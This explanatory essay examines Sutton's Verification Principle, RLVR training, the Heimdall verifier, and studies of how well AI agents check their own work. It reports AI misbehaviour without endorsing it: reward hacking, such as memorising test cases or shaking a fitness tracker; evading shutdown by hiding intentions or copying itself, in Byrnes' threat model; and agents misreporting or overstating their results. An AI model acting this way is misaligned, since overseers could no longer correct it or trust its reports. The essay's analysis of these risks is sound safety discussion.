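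In other respects the talk improves on the 2001 principle. The principle did not easily explain Neurogammon, which learned to play backgammon well by copying experts. Sutton now accepted that a mimic can be extremely useful, and said that only discovery requires evaluation. He also accepted that the evaluator can be a person. If someone asks for several pictures and picks the best, the whole process counts as discovery. But he thought AI would become fully autonomous only when the goal was available to the system itself.

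Sutton's list of systems that can discover also included AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code relies on a language model, but it can also run the code it writes and revise it when a test fails. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) used this example to argue that if Claude Code can make discoveries, a language model can be a powerful part of a system that discovers, and Sutton has not shown that research on language models is a dead end. The article accepted his argument about a model that only generates text, and treated the talk as an extension of the Bitter Lesson.

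Sutton had allowed for this objection. He said in the talk that some language models have additions that make them more than generative AI, and that his criticism applies to the extent that a model lacks these additions. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reported that his target was models that do not evaluate their own output at runtime. The objection therefore works against a general dismissal of language models, but not against his narrower claim. His account gives no reason to expect language models to fail at programming, where tests are plentiful, but it does suggest that they will have more trouble making discoveries in subjects where good tests are scarce or slow.

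### People as checkers and as overseers

In all these texts, Sutton wanted machines to depend less on people's judgment. In 2001 he described checking a machine's work as a burden designers should not have to carry. But someone who checks the work can also notice that the machine is doing something harmful and stop it. Silver and Sutton acknowledged that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and might be harder to interpret as they moved away from human ways of thinking.

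Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that even if AI could verify its outputs perfectly, high-stakes uses would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for it. They proposed attaching records to pieces of AI knowledge to show who has checked them and for what purpose. One senior engineer could then check a piece of programming advice for 99 other developers. This partly answers Sutton's worry that human checking limits how large a knowledge system can grow, but someone still has to notice when a record goes out of date.

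A more serious worry is that the machine may be checking the wrong thing. Silver and Sutton suggested letting users guide the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust how it combines these measurements according to how satisfied the user is. They thought this could often correct a bad goal by trial and error, but did not claim it would guarantee safety. For example, if a machine were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources.

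Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement-learning agents, agreed with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience, but thought their plan for controlling it would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) pointed out that a machine could raise a user's step count by attaching the fitness tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's approval, the machine could earn more reward by forcing the user to approve. He argued that adjusting the mix of measurements doesn't help if the machine can exploit every possible mix.

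Self-verification offers no protection here. The machine could correctly verify that the tracker had recorded more steps, but someone still has to notice that the user is no fitter.

The disagreement is about whether people could still correct the machine at that point. Developers can now switch off a misbehaving agent, change its reward and try again. Byrnes expected this to keep working for some time and then fail catastrophically, because an agent that is good enough at planning would find ways to avoid being switched off. It might hide its intentions, or copy itself to other computers before anyone noticed a problem. Byrnes based this on reasoning about how such agents learn and plan, not on an experiment with one that powerful. But Silver and Sutton assumed in their paperclip example that the agent would let people change its goal, and did not explain why a very capable agent would.

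Sutton's general reply to safety worries is that the greater danger comes from people who use fear to gain control. The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* reported that his examples of such control included calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power. He compared them to speech restrictions and tariffs. At an event in Singapore, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he said that central control would stifle cooperation, "the source of all that is good in the world", and could divide parties able to live together peacefully. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he recommended decentralised cooperation for both people and machines.

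Byrnes objected that Sutton seemed to recognise only two options, building superintelligent AI as fast as possible or preventing it forever through a global dictatorship. He argued that developers could also work out how to make such an AI care about people before building it. He doubted that cooperation would be enough without this, because a much stronger party may gain more by taking what it wants. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, he wrote, but many found it more profitable to kill or enslave them and take what they had.

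Sutton's concern about concentrated power is reasonable, but it is not an argument against human checking in general. A hospital can review the treatments its AI recommends, and a software company can review its AI's code, without giving anyone central control over AI. The Verification Principle doesn't require them to stop these reviews. A machine that can find its own factual errors would leave its overseers more time to ask whether it is pursuing the right goal.

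## Language models trained on checkable rewards

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, is the hardest case for the 2001 essay's argument. The model processes trillions of words, most of them written by people, and learns to predict each word from those before it. Nobody types in the facts one at a time, as people did for Cyc, and the model does not check them. Yet it can then answer questions about law, chemistry and the plots of novels. Large language models long ago exceeded the size limit that Sutton set for systems whose errors people have to find.

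In 2001 Sutton wrote of the "knowledge" in expert systems and in Cyc, even while complaining that they could not verify it. This makes it difficult for him to reply that a language model has no knowledge, because if Cyc's unchecked entries counted, what the model has learned should too.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, so "there's no ground truth". In reinforcement learning, he said, the right action is the one that brings reward, and a machine can test people's advice against that reward. Patel suggested that pretraining gives a model a good first guess, which experience can then correct. Sutton answered that a first guess has to be a guess about some truth, and that nothing in the language-model setup makes one thing right to say and another wrong.

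Patel objected that the model does predict what comes next, and learns when its prediction is wrong. Sutton replied that the next word is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. He said the model will not change if a conversation takes an unexpected turn.

Pretraining compares a model's predictions with the exact word the writer used, which a program can do without a person's judgment. But this is a poor test of facts. If most writers who mention the Great Wall of China and the Moon claim that you can see the wall from the Moon, a model that predicts this false claim will have a lower error than one that predicts the truth. So Sutton is right that pretraining doesn't test beliefs about the world. The beliefs can still be good, because many of the writers had tested them or learned them from someone who had. Some text also records outcomes, such as chess games and laboratory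 results, and a model that predicts the end of such a record well is predicting what happened.

Sutton's reply is stronger on keeping knowledge correct. After a town elects a new mayor, a model with fixed weights will keep naming the old one until someone retrains it or gives it the news. Pretraining is therefore evidence against the Verification Principle's claim that an AI can create knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself, but much weaker evidence against the same claim about maintaining knowledge.

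Patel also asked why developers could not extend to other fields the approach that had brought models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have a goal in mathematics, which is to find the proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case, closer to planning, because a machine can compute the consequences of assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

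### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem. They differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program checks each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with an answer key, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
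3. Correct answers receive a reward, such as 1, and wrong answers receive 0.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

One common version scores each answer against the others in its group. If *r* is an answer's reward, its score is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

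Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the words in the two right answers and lowers it for the other six, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. If only one answer is right, it scores +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all eight are right or all are wrong, no answer differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

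This is why the method needs a good starting point. A model with a 25% chance of solving a problem will produce at least one right answer in eight attempts about 90% of the time. With a 1% chance, that falls to about 8%. Patel had argued to Sutton that imitation gets a model to the point where it is sometimes right, and that training on results can improve it from there. Sutton granted that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it always had been, perhaps because researchers get locked into it. RLVR shows that a system can start from unverified knowledge and then improve by checking, but it doesn't settle Sutton's view, which is a forecast about which approach will win in the end.

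Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI named the method in *Tulu 3* (2024), and noted that others had already done similar work. Developers had commonly taken the reward from a second model, trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The Allen Institute team replaced that model with a checking program and trained on about 30,000 problems. Half were mathematics problems, and half were instructions with constraints that a program could test. The gains were modest, with the smaller of their two main models rising from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of school mathematics problems.

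Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed much larger gains. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped the usual stage in which a model copies worked solutions, and trained one version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, directly on checked answers, with 16 attempts at each question. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers had not taught it how to reason, but it learned to write longer solutions in which it went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches.

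This kind of training rewards only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel each other out gets the same reward as a sound one.

### Is the AI checking itself?

No person judges the individual answers during RLVR, and the model changes in response to the results. TD-Gammon learned in much the same way. People also supplied the rules of backgammon, so human-written answer keys do not by themselves disqualify RLVR.

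The rules of backgammon decide every possible game, so TD-Gammon could play any number of games without further help. But an answer key covers only problems that somebody has already solved. Each new problem needs its own answer, and if that answer is wrong, the model learns to give it.

The answer key is also missing when people use the model, because they mostly ask questions whose answers they don't know. The model can then check its answers only with the methods it learned in training. RLVR therefore satisfies Sutton's principle fairly well during training, on the problems it covers. Whether the model can verify anything afterwards depends on how well those methods work on new problems.

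### Heimdall

Shi and Jin (2025) opened the abstract of their paper *Heimdall* with Sutton's statement of the Verification Principle and cited his essay. At ByteDance, they trained a language model to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems are right.

Heimdall receives a problem and a proposed solution, reasons about them, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. In training, its reward was +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Another model had written 16 solutions to each problem. Shi and Jin left out problems that this model always or never solved, because Heimdall might have learned from them to judge a problem's difficulty instead of looking for mistakes in the solution.

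Heimdall's accuracy at judging solutions to the 2024 AIME rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. Shi and Jin also used that competition to choose which saved version of the model to keep, so the figure may slightly overstate its accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, which is the fairer test, Heimdall reached about 96% when it judged each solution many times and took a majority vote, compared with 97.5% on the 2024 problems. More votes didn't remove the remaining errors, because the model made the same mistakes consistently.

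Shi and Jin then used the verdicts to choose among many solutions to the same problem. They scored each candidate answer *a* as

*r*(*a*) − α ln(*NM*) / (*N*ₐ*M* + 1)

where *r*(*a*) is the share of favourable verdicts, *N* is the number of solutions, *M* is the number of verdicts on each, and *N*ₐ is the number of solutions that reached *a*. The second term penalises answers that few solutions reached, since a handful of favourable verdicts could be luck. With 64 solutions, 16 verdicts on each and α = 0.1, an answer that one solution reached loses 0.04, while an answer that 20 solutions reached loses only 0.002.

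This method raised one solver's score on the 2025 AIME from 54.2% to 83.3%. A perfect judge would have scored 93.3% with the same solutions. The difference was three problems that Heimdall missed. They involved spatial reasoning, a weakness of both the solver and the model Heimdall was built from, and a model is a poor check on another that shares its weaknesses.

Heimdall had trained only on problems with a definite final answer, so Shi and Jin also tried it on ten proofs from mathematical olympiads. Experts found two correct and eight flawed, and Heimdall judged nine of the ten correctly. That is encouraging, but a verifier that rejected every proof would have been right about eight of them.

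The test closest to Sutton's idea of maintaining knowledge used NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems. Shi and Jin sampled 8,192 problems that a language model had generated, along with their solutions, and had Heimdall judge each pair eight times. Heimdall confidently rejected nearly half. Shi and Jin checked ten of the pairs that it had rejected every time, and all ten were flawed. In one, about a rabbit hopping at random around a board, the correct probability was not among the multiple-choice options. The creators of NuminaMath had separately found that this synthetic data slightly hurt the models they trained on it. Shi and Jin did not report a similar check of the pairs that Heimdall accepted, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

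A program labelled Heimdall's training solutions by comparing each final answer with a reference answer. Heimdall then found errors in problems for which it had no trustworthy answer key. This goes further towards Sutton's goal than an answer key does, although Heimdall still learned to verify from answers that people had provided.

### Similar ideas that did not come from Sutton

Wei proposed a related idea, which he calls "verifier's law", without mentioning Sutton. It holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He wrote that training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, and many checks can run at once. The results of the checks should also correlate closely with the quality of the solutions and allow solutions to be ranked, not just passed or failed.

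Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks proposed for AI were easy to check, and that AI had solved them. But he pointed out that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular if it is hard to check. That leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so we can't tell from the benchmarks alone whether AI succeeded because checking was easy. His explanation of why easy checking helps is more persuasive. Fast, reliable checks let a neural network take many learning steps and get a lot of information from each.

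Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar point in *Verifiability* (2025). He wrote that traditional software automates what people can specify, while the newer kind automates what they can verify.

Both ideas concern which tasks developers can train AI to do, whereas Sutton's principle concerns who must do the checking. Wei recommends preparing answer keys and test cases in advance to make a task easier to check. Sutton would ask who wrote them and who will correct them. A model trained under ideal conditions could also have no way to detect its own mistakes when in use. This is consistent with verifier's law, but such a model would not meet Sutton's standard.

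### How well AI systems check their work in late 2026

AI systems check their own work best in formal mathematics. A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Like the rules of backgammon, and unlike an answer key, the checker also applies to problems nobody has solved yet. A system can submit a proof, learn which step failed, and try again repeatedly without a person judging each attempt. By late 2026, AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs of research-level results. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

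Checks are much less reliable when the AI has to design them. Luo, Wei and colleagues studied ten language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026). In one example, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start. The agent tested it on an address that included a port number, saw that the script had misread the address, and fixed the problem.

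To find out how often such checks work, the researchers identified when an agent first had a complete solution. They recreated that state on a fresh system, ran the benchmark's official test, and compared the result with that of the agent's own check.

| Measure | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.53% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.43% |
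| Solutions with a reported error that really were wrong | 92.65% |
| Solutions that passed the check and really were right | 51.52% |
| Detected errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.36% |

A pass is weak evidence partly because most first attempts were wrong. Suppose that 30 of 100 first solutions are right. Agents passed 90% of correct solutions, so they would pass about 27 of these, but they would also pass about 27 of the 70 wrong ones. A pass would therefore raise a solution's chance of being right from 30% to only about 50%.

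Agents' work after their first solution raised their success rate by an average of 25.4 percentage points. But an agent that misunderstands a task may build the same misunderstanding into its test, which would explain some of the missed errors.

Luo and colleagues also showed that agents can learn to check better. A weaker model wrote a first solution, a stronger one then tested and repaired it, and the weaker model was trained on the successful repairs. Its success rate rose by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model. Repairs counted as successful if they passed an official test, so this training also relied on an outside standard.

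Office work and research often have no official test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

A model can detect a failure and still misinterpret its cause. In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned none. It reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities rather than a fault in its own setup. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found similar overconfidence in AI agents asked to invent a training method. The best attempt achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method, and the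 agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

Earlier research found that language models acting as judges tend to favour their own text, which makes them less reliable at checking it. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered four models corrections to drafts that had broken an instruction. A program had confirmed that each draft broke the instruction and that the correction fixed it. The models showed little or no bias towards their own text. Perhaps the bias matters less when a task has an exact standard, but the experiment covered only one kind of task.

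### When the check is faulty

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists, and tests it on the same three lists each time. A program that stores the three sorted lists will pass without being able to sort anything. If one of a model's eight attempts uses this shortcut and the other seven fail, the shortcut scores +2.65 in the calculation above, the same as a program that really sorts, so training will make the shortcut more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. It doesn't require any intention to cheat, because the algorithm reinforces whatever passes.

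Trained models are especially vulnerable as verifiers because they can score answers higher for features unrelated to quality. For this reason, DeepSeek's researchers avoided them in mathematics and programming. They needed one to reward helpfulness, which no simple program can measure, and trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. They used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

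Exact checks can also cause problems. In *Tulu 3*, models that moved further from their starting point when trained on the reward usually had lower average scores on a wider set of tests.

The problem remained in November 2026. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought OpenAI's newest model was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran tentative tests and found that recent models still exploited weaknesses in how their work was graded.

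A model can pass a test without completing the task, and someone still has to notice when that happens. For now that is often a person who reads the model's work. Developers can then add test cases or hide some of them from the model, but the model may find new shortcuts, which someone also has to catch. Sutton wanted to free people from maintaining the facts in an AI system, but much of that work has been replaced by maintaining the tests.
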